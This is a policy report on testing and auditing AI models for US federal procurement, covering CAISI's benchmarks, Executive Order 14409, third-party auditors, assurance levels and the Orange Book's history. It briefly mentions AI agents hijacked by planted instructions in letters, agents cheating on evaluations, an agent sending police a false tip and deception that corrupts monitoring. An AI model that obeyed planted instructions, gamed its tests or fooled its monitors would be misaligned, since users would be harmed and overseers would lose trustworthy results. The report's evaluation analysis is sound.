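To combine the results, CAISSI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The statisticians find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

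The single score depends on choices that a buyer can't see from the number alone. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, although a buyer of coding software cares little about mathematics competitions. It estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the challenges. It acknowledged that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and computing budget. Two honest testers can therefore report different scores for the same model, so a contract that sets a minimum score also has to specify those test conditions.

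An agency choosing a model could use CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to check a vendor's claims about ability or cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. But the capability scores are almost no help in predicting whether an AI agent that handles email would follow an instruction planted in a message.

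A later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was more relevant to that question. NIST (2026) reported that the model may be harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, according to NIST's full report, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also get around the safeguards.

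### Why test sets need upkeep

The DeepSeek results also show how a test can become too easy to be useful. All four models that CAISI compared scored between 93% and 96% on the PUMaC mathematics problems, so their scores were too close to rank them. Someone has to replace such a test with a harder one.

Another problem is that the answers to public tasks may end up in a model's training data. CAISI kept PortBench private and used a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 and 33 percentage points on those two tests, but by only 7 on the public SWE-bench Verified. Training on public tasks could explain this pattern, but so could a real difference in skills. The hacking benchmark supports the second explanation, because it drew its challenges from an established training platform and still showed a gap of 39 points. Either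 way, a buyer who looked only at SWE-bench Verified would have thought the two models much closer than they were on PortBench.

Mistakes in the tasks can also distort scores. Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 coding tasks have faulty graders that reject correct solutions. A flawless programmer would score 90%, so a model that scores 95% must have passed at least five of the faulty tasks, perhaps because it saw the expected answers in training. The agency might then buy a model that memorized answers over one that programs better. To prevent this, the maintainers have to inspect the tasks that strong models keep failing and publish corrections, and the agency has to record which version of the benchmark it used.

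Models can also exploit a grader that works as intended. NIST reported that CAISI had published research on AI agents that try to cheat on standardized evaluations to raise their scores. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a test may also confirm that an agent booked the right flight but miss a huge mistake it made on the way. Maintainers therefore have to examine the whole record of an agent's steps, which takes longer than checking the final answer.

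Attack sets go out of date fastest. CAISSI has built an automated red-teaming system that generates attacks, keeps the most effective ones and varies them over many rounds. The system measures how much effort it takes to break each model. This measure should stay useful longer than a score on a fixed list of attacks, because the attacks change along with the model.

Even sound evaluation results go out of date. NIST's earlier report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in cost as well as performance and security. By April 2026, DeepSeek's new model was often cheaper than models of similar ability.

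### Learning from incidents

Real failures can reveal gaps that no test author thought of. AP reported that an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A test author could turn this case into a scenario that checks whether an agent contacts outsiders without permission. But the author would need to know which model the agent ran on, what tools it had and what it did before it sent the tip, and news stories seldom include these details.

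The White House's Action Plan recommended that NIST and CAISI strengthen the government's capacity to respond to AI incidents. GSA's clause now requires vendors to report some incidents within 72 hours. These reports help the agency contain the damage, but they improve future tests only if someone also sends the details to the people who maintain the test sets.

The closest thing to a central channel is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The Treasury Department leads it, and companies take part voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. A letter that hijacks an AI agent may not fit this system, because the weakness often has no patch. Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling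 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A channel for reporting incidents to test authors could be fairly simple. Agencies could record the attack and the system's configuration, remove personal data, and send the record to CAISI. The center could add the attack to a private test set and tell agencies using similar systems to retest them. Vendors would probably report more if the center kept their names out of its public summaries.

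### The GSA partnership and USAi

In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, a platform where agencies can try generative AI tools and choose which to buy. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), they plan to write guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and to provide tools for measuring its performance afterward. GSA added that CAISI would help it select and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. Other agencies would receive checklists they could adapt.

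GSA's contract clause gives the benefits agency the right to assess a chatbot, but it doesn't provide staff who know how. This partnership could solve that problem by providing a shared method, which the agency could use to run its closed cases through several models on USAi and compare the results with another agency's. The agency would still have to test the mail agent in its own configuration, because the version on USAi would lack the agency's payment software and caseworkers.

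The agreement does not require any vendor to pass a test. There is also little evidence so far that evaluations influence purchases. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's findings in procurement, and attributed this partly to confusion within the AI industry about how useful benchmarks are. It also cited a Government Accountability Office finding that four agencies, including GSA, did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. If GSA recorded which tests predicted problems in use, the partnership would help to correct the tests as well as spread them.

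### CAISSI's money, leadership and independence

AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for this year, because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Even the whole $10 million would pay for only 33 exercises like the illustrative $300,000 one described earlier. The center also has to pay its permanent staff, build test sets and write guidance, so it cannot test every AI product that agencies buy.

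Congress has considered giving the center more money. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June, would provide $20 million and write the center's role into law. A role set in law would make it harder for an administration to sideline the center and might help the center recruit.

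Recruiting a director for the center has been difficult. In April, the White House forced out the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and NIST's director has since served as the center's acting director.

In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the new executive order into effect. At first, assessments of two Chinese models still came out. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, and the center later published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the UK AI Security Institute. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports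 had stopped, and in November AP wrote that the center no longer published its research.

The White House has become more involved in the center's daily work. In October, it planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, two former officials told AP that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

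Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, which in his view overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The fear of political interference is especially relevant to procurement. If CAISSI reported a serious flaw in Claude, rival vendors might welcome the result and Anthropic might blame the feud, and an agency would have no published method for settling the dispute.

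The opposing argument is that being closer to the president could bring CAISI prominence and money. A White House official also blamed the planned transfers on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The center does need more influence. Its staff appear to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted it in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

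The UK AI Security Institute's experience suggests that a testing body can have political access and still make its work visible. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. In their reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISSI. This comparison may be unfair to CAISSI, which shares some results with developers in confidence, but a buyer cannot rely on results it never sees. White House supervision of CAISSI would do less harm if the center had to publish its methods and results on a fixed schedule, leaving out only dangerous details.

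### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave security agencies the leading part in testing models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set out this process:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks for models' advanced cyber capabilities. They had 60 days to do so.
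2. They set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."
3. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.
4. A developer may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access to the model so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

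The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public release may come later. Sharing a model is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers don't participate, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA can benchmark a model without the developer's agreement and may choose not to tell the company the result. Other government powers also encourage developers to cooperate. In June, the administration used export controls to limit foreign access to Anthropic's new system after the company's partners reported ways around the system's safeguards. A developer that wants to avoid similar treatment has good reason to show officials its next model early.

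NIST has only a consulting role in designing the process. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the final decision on each model belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA has facilities for classified work and staff who understand cyberattacks. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, and that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

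The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while cleared officials still make the final decision. These centers already do secret work for the government and do not depend on developers' money. Adding an assessor would take time and resources, which could be a problem when the government has a model for only 30 days. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies have no way to tell whether they qualify.

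The administration had finished the voluntary framework by August 3, but a White House official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An agency cannot reasonably base a contract clause on a framework that bidders have not seen.

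### Whether a classified test can support a contract requirement

Cyber tests benefit from secrecy because published tasks could end up in training data, and some might teach attackers useful techniques. Secrecy also causes fewer problems in a classified purchase, where the vendor's cleared staff could read the requirement and dispute the result.

A classified benchmark is much harder to use in an ordinary civilian purchase. If a benefits agency required a model to "pass the NSA's cyber benchmark," the vendor would not know what it had promised or how much a repair might cost. The official who signs the authorization to operate might lack the clearance to read the result. A losing bidder could not find out whether the NSA had tested the wrong version of its model.

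The NSA's designation is also a poor substitute for a pass mark. A covered model has strong cyber capabilities, which make it dangerous to some users and valuable to others. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals and community banks obtain such models for defense where appropriate. A model below the threshold could still follow instructions in a letter and send an applicant's file to a stranger.

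A contract could still require the vendor to notify the agency, restrict the mail agent's tools and allow another test if the NSA designated the agent's model. The vendor could comply without seeing the benchmark. But the order lets officials decide whether to share an assessment with the developer, and a vendor that only builds on another company's model might not learn of the designation. The NSA would also need to notify the agencies that use the model.

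The benchmark could support stronger requirements if the government kept only the dangerous parts secret. CAISSI published its PortBench scores and a brief description of the test without releasing the tasks. The NSA could similarly publish an unclassified statement of the version tested, the date and a broad level of capability, and let the developer challenge errors through staff with security clearances. Without such a statement, a civilian agency should base its pass mark on tests whose methods both it and the vendor can read.

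## Independent AI assessors and the bodies that check them

An agency that cannot see the NSA's results or get help from CAISI's small staff may turn to an assessor outside government. The assessor needs enough access to judge the model, and the agency needs a reason to trust an assessor that the vendor may have chosen and paid.

### Who can test a frontier model

A few specialist organizations, many of them nonprofits, test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), Apollo Research looks mainly for deceptive behavior, SecureBio for biological risks, and Gray Swan and FAR.AI for ways around a model's safeguards. Conventional security firms can check a developer's networks, but testing for AI-specific weaknesses is much less developed.

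How much a tester can learn depends on what the developer lets it see:

| Access | What the tester sees | What it could reveal about the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's replies to chosen inputs | Whether a planted instruction works |
| Gray-box | Part of the system's workings, such as its intermediate reasoning | Whether the agent noticed the attack and obeyed anyway |
| White-box | The model's weights, design and internal activity | Whether a repair changed how the model handles such letters or only blocked one wording |
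| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs and versions without safeguards | Whether the developer had trained the model on the test letters |

Most outside testers get only black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. Some developers change the model during the test, which makes the earlier results useless, and many will not commit to keeping the testers' questions out of their training data. Even so, the British and American government institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed.

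Philanthropists and AI developers pay for most independent AI assessments. A tester that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test its next model, so the tester has a reason to play down unfavorable findings.

In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced that "embedded evaluators" from Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, would work inside Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and would observe training, release decisions and safety practices. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, or 20 times the budget that AP reports for CAISSI.

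Embedded evaluators could discover things that no outsider with a customer account would. But the developer would be helping to fund its own examiners. Anthropic has indicated that pooled industry money or a government mechanism might eventually pay for independent evaluation. It was also discussing pilot programs with METR, a nonprofit tester.

### What a frontier AI audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits, which would be broader than red-team exercises but include their results as evidence. An independent party would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

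The auditors would look at four types of risk. Two of them, deliberate misuse and theft of models or data, have appeared throughout the debate on AI security. The other two are unintended behavior, such as an agent permanently deleting important files, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The proposal's most distinctive feature is that auditors would examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent what they call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen, and each could mislead the benefits agency:

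- The auditors test the developer's best-known model, while the agency uses a custom version with weaker safeguards.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the report no longer describes the product.
- The model refuses harmful requests in a chat but carries them out when an agent breaks the work into innocent-looking steps.
- The developer protects customers' logins well but stores the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any safeguards.

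To catch such errors, auditors would study the developer's computing hardware and management as well as its models. A company that could not account for a large share of its computing power, for example, might have trained an undisclosed model. Auditors might also learn from staff interviews that managers routinely overrode the safety team, whatever the written policy required.

The proposal covers only developers of closed-weight models. It leaves out companies that build products on someone else's model without greatly extending its abilities, probably including the small firm that built the mail agent. The agency would learn from an audit of the developer whether the underlying model was built using sound practices, but it would still have to test the mail agent.

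### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They do so because one audit may take three weeks and another three years to reach the same conclusion, and a buyer should not give the two audits equal weight.

| Level | Typical access | Duration and rough cost | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
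|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
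| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

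Auditors at AAL-1 rely heavily on the company's own statements, while those at AAL-2 rely mainly on direct evidence. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the developer's internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. Confirming that the models match would help the benefits agency, because its caseworkers do not use the copy the auditors tested.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They designed AAL-4 for extreme cases, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, so it would be excessive for a benefits office.

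The dates for the two highest levels deserve skepticism because they depend on significant investment beginning soon, and the same paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. The cost figures are also rough estimates. Several authors work for organizations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and those organizations could gain work from a rule requiring audits.

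Even lower-level audits cost too much for a single small purchase. But auditors examine a developer once for all its customers, so if 100 agencies relied on the same $600,000 audit, each agency's share would be $6,000. This would require the agencies to accept one another's evidence and the developer to let them read it.

An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the product is, so an AAL-3 audit can conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. A vendor could satisfy a clause that required only "an AAL-2 audit" even if the audit found serious failings. The agency has to name the level, the standard that the vendor must meet, and the changes after which the conclusion expires.

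### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Even a skilled, well-informed assessor can have a reason to please somebody, and the four arrangements below differ mainly in who that is.

| Arrangement | The assessor's incentive | Who bears the cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor chooses and pays | Win the vendor's next contract | The vendor, which may raise its price | Vendors look for lenient assessors |
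| The vendor pays and a public body assigns | Stay on the public body's list | The vendor, plus the cost of running the public body | Delays, or assessors with the wrong skills |
| The government pays | Satisfy the officials who ordered the test | Taxpayers | Too few tests, or pressure from officials |
| A federally funded research center assesses | Satisfy the sponsoring agency | Taxpayers, partly through existing contracts | Reluctance to contradict the sponsor |

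Financial auditing shows what can happen when clients choose their own auditors. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both fees if it had audited Enron honestly, and it had helped design some of the arrangements it audited.

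Rules can weaken this incentive. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations founded in December 2025, has published a standard, AEF-1, that prohibits making payment depend on the results. Other professions ban consulting for audit clients, impose a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client, or cap the share of a firm's income that can come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. If all clients paid the same fee, an audit firm would need at least seven to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%. The frontier AI industry may be too small for that, unless auditors also take other work.

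If a public body assigned the assessor, a vendor could no longer choose a lenient one. The vendor would pay a set fee or a levy into a common fund. The body would need enough assessors with the right expertise for each job. Without them, it might send a biosecurity specialist to test payment software, or leave a vendor waiting six months for an assessor. The vendor could still obstruct the work by withholding access, so the contract would have to specify what access the assessor gets.

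Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 toward payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They did not choose a model because they found little evidence on which works best. They suggested that insurers could pay auditors, since an insurer loses money if an auditor understates a risk.

If the government pays an assessor directly, the assessor no longer depends on the vendor's money, but that does not make the assessor neutral. The office that ordered the mail agent may have promised it to caseworkers by spring, and a bad result would embarrass the office's managers. Tests would also compete for funding with everything else in the budget.

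#### The research-center proposal

In a Federation of American Scientists proposal written in October 2026, Mingyan Liu calls on the Defense Department to designate some federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors of AI models under Executive Order 14409. Universities and other private organizations run these centers for the government under long-term agreements. The candidates are MIT Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

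The centers do not take money from developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Liu considers the added cost manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

This solves the conflict of interest with developers, but the centers would still depend on the government. Liu considers their working relationships with the agencies that run the tests an advantage, and they do help with clearances and speed. But they could also make a center slow to tell its sponsor that the sponsor's benchmark is flawed.

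The proposal therefore suits classified cyber tests better than ordinary civilian purchases, for which a benefits agency would probably have to compete with military sponsors for the centers' time. For civilian purchases, having a public body assign the assessors seems better in principle, because vendors would pay most of the cost but could not choose who assessed them. This arrangement would work only if the public body had a reliable list of competent assessors.

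### How accreditation works

Accreditation produces such a list. The accrediting body starts with a written standard of competence. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic tier that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with separate endorsements for specialties such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. A biosecurity endorsement would not entitle a firm to test the mail agent.

The body's inspectors would then read records of the applicant's past tests, interview its staff, and check how it protects stolen-pension scenarios and unreleased models from leaks. They would also examine who pays the firm and whether any of its testers own shares in a developer.

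A tidy office and good records do not show that a firm can find flaws, so the body also needs a proficiency test, in which it gives applicants a problem whose answer it already knows. It could build a mail agent with ten hidden weaknesses and require each firm to find at least eight. Suppose that a strong firm has a 90% chance of finding each weakness and a weak one a 50% chance, and that the finds are independent. The number found then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of passing is

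P(pass) = Σ C(10, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(10 − *k*), summed over *k* = 8, 9 and 10

where *q* is the firm's chance of finding each weakness. The strong firm would pass about 93% of the time and the weak one about 5%. If the body set the bar at five weaknesses, the weak firm would pass about 62% of the time. The body would also have to replace the weaknesses regularly, because firms would soon learn what to look for.

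Finally, the body must be able to withdraw accreditation, or a firm could stop working carefully once it qualified. To justify withdrawal, the body needs evidence, such as the results of a second firm repeating the same audit with the same access. A buyer such as the benefits agency would then have to know which of its products the firm had passed, and its contract should specify who pays to retest them.

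Brundage and colleagues would give these tasks to a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, but the nonprofit could pay higher salaries than a federal agency. The model has a mixed record. The accounting board's inspections have repeatedly found auditors who followed procedures without paying enough attention to what might be wrong.

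In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field create an accreditation program for frontier AI auditors. California has since adopted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A federal agency could consult the results, but it should first check which skills the state examines. It should be equally careful with conventional security credentials, such as those of the assessors who check cloud services for FedRAMP, because a firm that audits servers well may not know how to hijack an AI agent.

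### Legal protection and the shortage of testers

A developer might close a red-teamer's account or sue over a breach of its terms of service, and fear of either can keep people from looking for flaws or publishing them. GSA's clause protects only the government's own assessments from such terms, so it does not cover a university researcher who finds a flaw using a personal account.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" to protect testers who follow disclosed rules of engagement, report flaws responsibly, and neither take nor misuse sensitive information. Developers would not be able to sue these testers over the test or suspend their accounts. Developers can offer much of this protection without new legislation by publishing permission to test, a place to report findings, and a promise not to retaliate.

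The conditions matter because a criminal could also claim to be doing research. But if a court decides only afterward whether a tester met them, a cautious tester may still decide not to test. Precise rules, such as a list of permitted targets and methods, would help more than a general promise to protect testers who act in good faith.

Professional auditors also risk being sued. A small firm that earned $300,000 from an audit could face a claim for far more if its findings drove down the developer's share price, or if a product it had approved caused a disaster. The firm might sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Yet if the law shielded both the auditor and the developer, an injured person might have nobody to sue. A reasonable compromise would protect honest findings from a developer's retaliation but leave auditors liable for careless work.

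Even with legal protection, few people would be available to do the tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI safety evaluation. They put METR at 21 to 50 employees, Apollo Research at about 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff.

Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse, because many of the best-qualified people own shares in a frontier developer or recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company but let other team members hold them if they disclose them. They would also let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. They suggest training academics to audit part time and pairing large professional firms with small specialist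 ones.

These measures would expand the supply, but a large firm could put its name on work it barely understood. The lead auditor should therefore sign the findings and take responsibility for all of them, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. An agency can also ask for the names and experience of the people who will attack its system.

### New demand for auditors

Demand for AI auditors is growing before the field has agreed on how to qualify them. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under the one-page agreement, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent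 board committee reviews the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The Accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that administration officials met the signatories on December 3 and set dates for their commitments. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by December 31, 2026. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

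A company may hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. Starting early could help if the auditor finds gaps in the draft standards. But an auditor that helps write those standards will later judge its own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

The Accord shares the main weakness of the vendor-pays arrangement, since each company hires its own auditor. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies under audit would help decide what counts as adequate. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

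States have begun to create legal duties through California's auditor laws and Illinois's SB 315, which requires safety audits. Neither state controls what federal agencies buy, but a developer that must undergo an audit for Illinois could offer the same report to the benefits agency. If the states' requirements differ, developers may prefer to pay for one audit that satisfies the strictest.

Congress is considering a national version in the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill in November, according to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state AI laws that are less strict. Her Republican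 co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

None of these efforts has yet produced an agreed national definition of a sufficient frontier AI audit. dpa-AFX reported that the field had no established standards for an evaluator's access, reporting or funding when Anthropic and Accenture announced their partnership. The Accord leaves its standards to later meetings. A company could therefore truthfully say it has an external auditor, whether that auditor reads a few policies or inspects every training run.

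Even so, federal buyers could soon receive such reports. GSA's clause lets a prime contractor use existing audit documents to show that a subcontractor is fit, so a contractor that builds on a signatory's model might submit the Accord auditor's report. The benefits agency should ask which version of the model the auditors examined, what access they had, which standard they applied, who chose and paid them, and whether its own security staff may read the full report.

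## Laboratory certification of computer products and cryptography

Federal buyers faced the same questions about ordinary computer products in the 1980s, when the Defense Department began checking commercial operating systems against a published security standard. Commercial laboratories later took over most of the testing. One of the resulting programs covers cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and reveals tampering. That program still determines which products agencies may use to encrypt sensitive data.

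### The Orange Book

By 1970, the Air Force's airlift command wanted to plan a few secret missions on a large computer that staff without security clearances would also use. Experts told the Defense Department that no existing system could keep the secret information from those staff. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the department first paid researchers and contractors to build secure systems, then decided in the late 1970s to publish criteria and test the products that vendors built to meet them. An evaluation center opened inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981, and two years later the department published the criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of the cover.

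| Class | Name | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing |
| C1 | Discretionary protection | Users decide who may open their files |
| C2 | Controlled access | Records of who did what, and no leftover data in new files |
| B1 | Labeled protection | Labels such as "Secret", which the system enforces whatever users want |
| B2 and B3 | Structured protection and security domains | A more rigorous design, at B3 with a small core that checks every access |
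| A1 | Verified design | Mathematical analysis of the design |

The center expected vendors to begin at C2 and work upward, but some received lower ratings than they had expected. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, a program that controls access to files, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 the center rated it C1, apparently because a new file could still contain data from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought that preventing this would slow the system too much. A competing product did prevent it and earned C2, so the ratings gave agencies useful information for choosing between the two.

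Later disputes were harder to settle because the criteria used terms that only their authors fully understood. For example, C2 required controls on "named objects", and vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether these included the channels running programs use to exchange data. The drafts had listed example systems for each class, but the authors dropped them, so evaluators had no agreed cases to compare products with. Lipner quotes a 1988 entry from an online forum that vendors and evaluators shared, which defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." Evaluators also began to demand design documents even for the lower classes. Vendors hired people to write these documents, but the vendors' programmers did not use them.

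The center completed only 20 evaluations from 1984 through 1990. Some covered newer versions of products it had already evaluated, so agencies had fewer than 20 products to choose from. In 1987, a government committee tried to create demand by requiring agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Completed evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline, and fell to three in 1998.

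The mandate worked partly because most large vendors submitted their standard operating systems, which made it hard for an agency to buy one without a C2 evaluation. But the center had given up much of its original aim. Vendors started no new products at B2 or above, because few customers wanted them. In a Navy experiment with military email, a system that strictly enforced secrecy labels was almost unusable. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes applied to standalone computers, while offices were connecting theirs to networks.

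Lipner, who reviewed the original criteria, concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He credits it with making vendors more aware of security. The features that C2 required are common today, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. He thinks the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. AI developers sell to an even larger private market, so a demanding federal standard could fail for the same reason if other customers do not want what it requires.

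### The Common Criteria

Only US vendors could use the NSA's center. Other countries set up their own programs, and a vendor that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. In the late 1990s, several governments agreed on an international standard, the Common Criteria. The NSA and NIST had already founded the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American program through accredited commercial laboratories.

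The vendor starts by writing a "security target", a statement of what its product does to protect data. A government may also publish a "protection profile", which sets out what it wants from a type of product, such as a firewall. The vendor then chooses a laboratory and negotiates a price, and the laboratory tests the product and reads its documentation. Government validators check the laboratory's work and issue a certificate. The certificate traditionally named one of seven evaluation assurance levels, which describe how closely the laboratory examined the product. A product could reach a high level and still offer weak protection if the vendor had claimed only weak protection.

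GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, found that vendors could also withdraw a feature from the evaluation after the laboratory discovered a flaw in it. If a laboratory broke into a firewall through its remote login page, for example, the vendor could leave that page out of the security target and receive a certificate for the rest without fixing the flaw. An agency would notice only if it read the security target.

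From July 1, 2002, federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated commercial security products for national security systems, which handle classified or intelligence information. Agencies could defer compliance case by case if no evaluated product met their needs or included the latest technology. The rule seems to have attracted vendors. NIAP listed about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, when laboratories were evaluating another 142.

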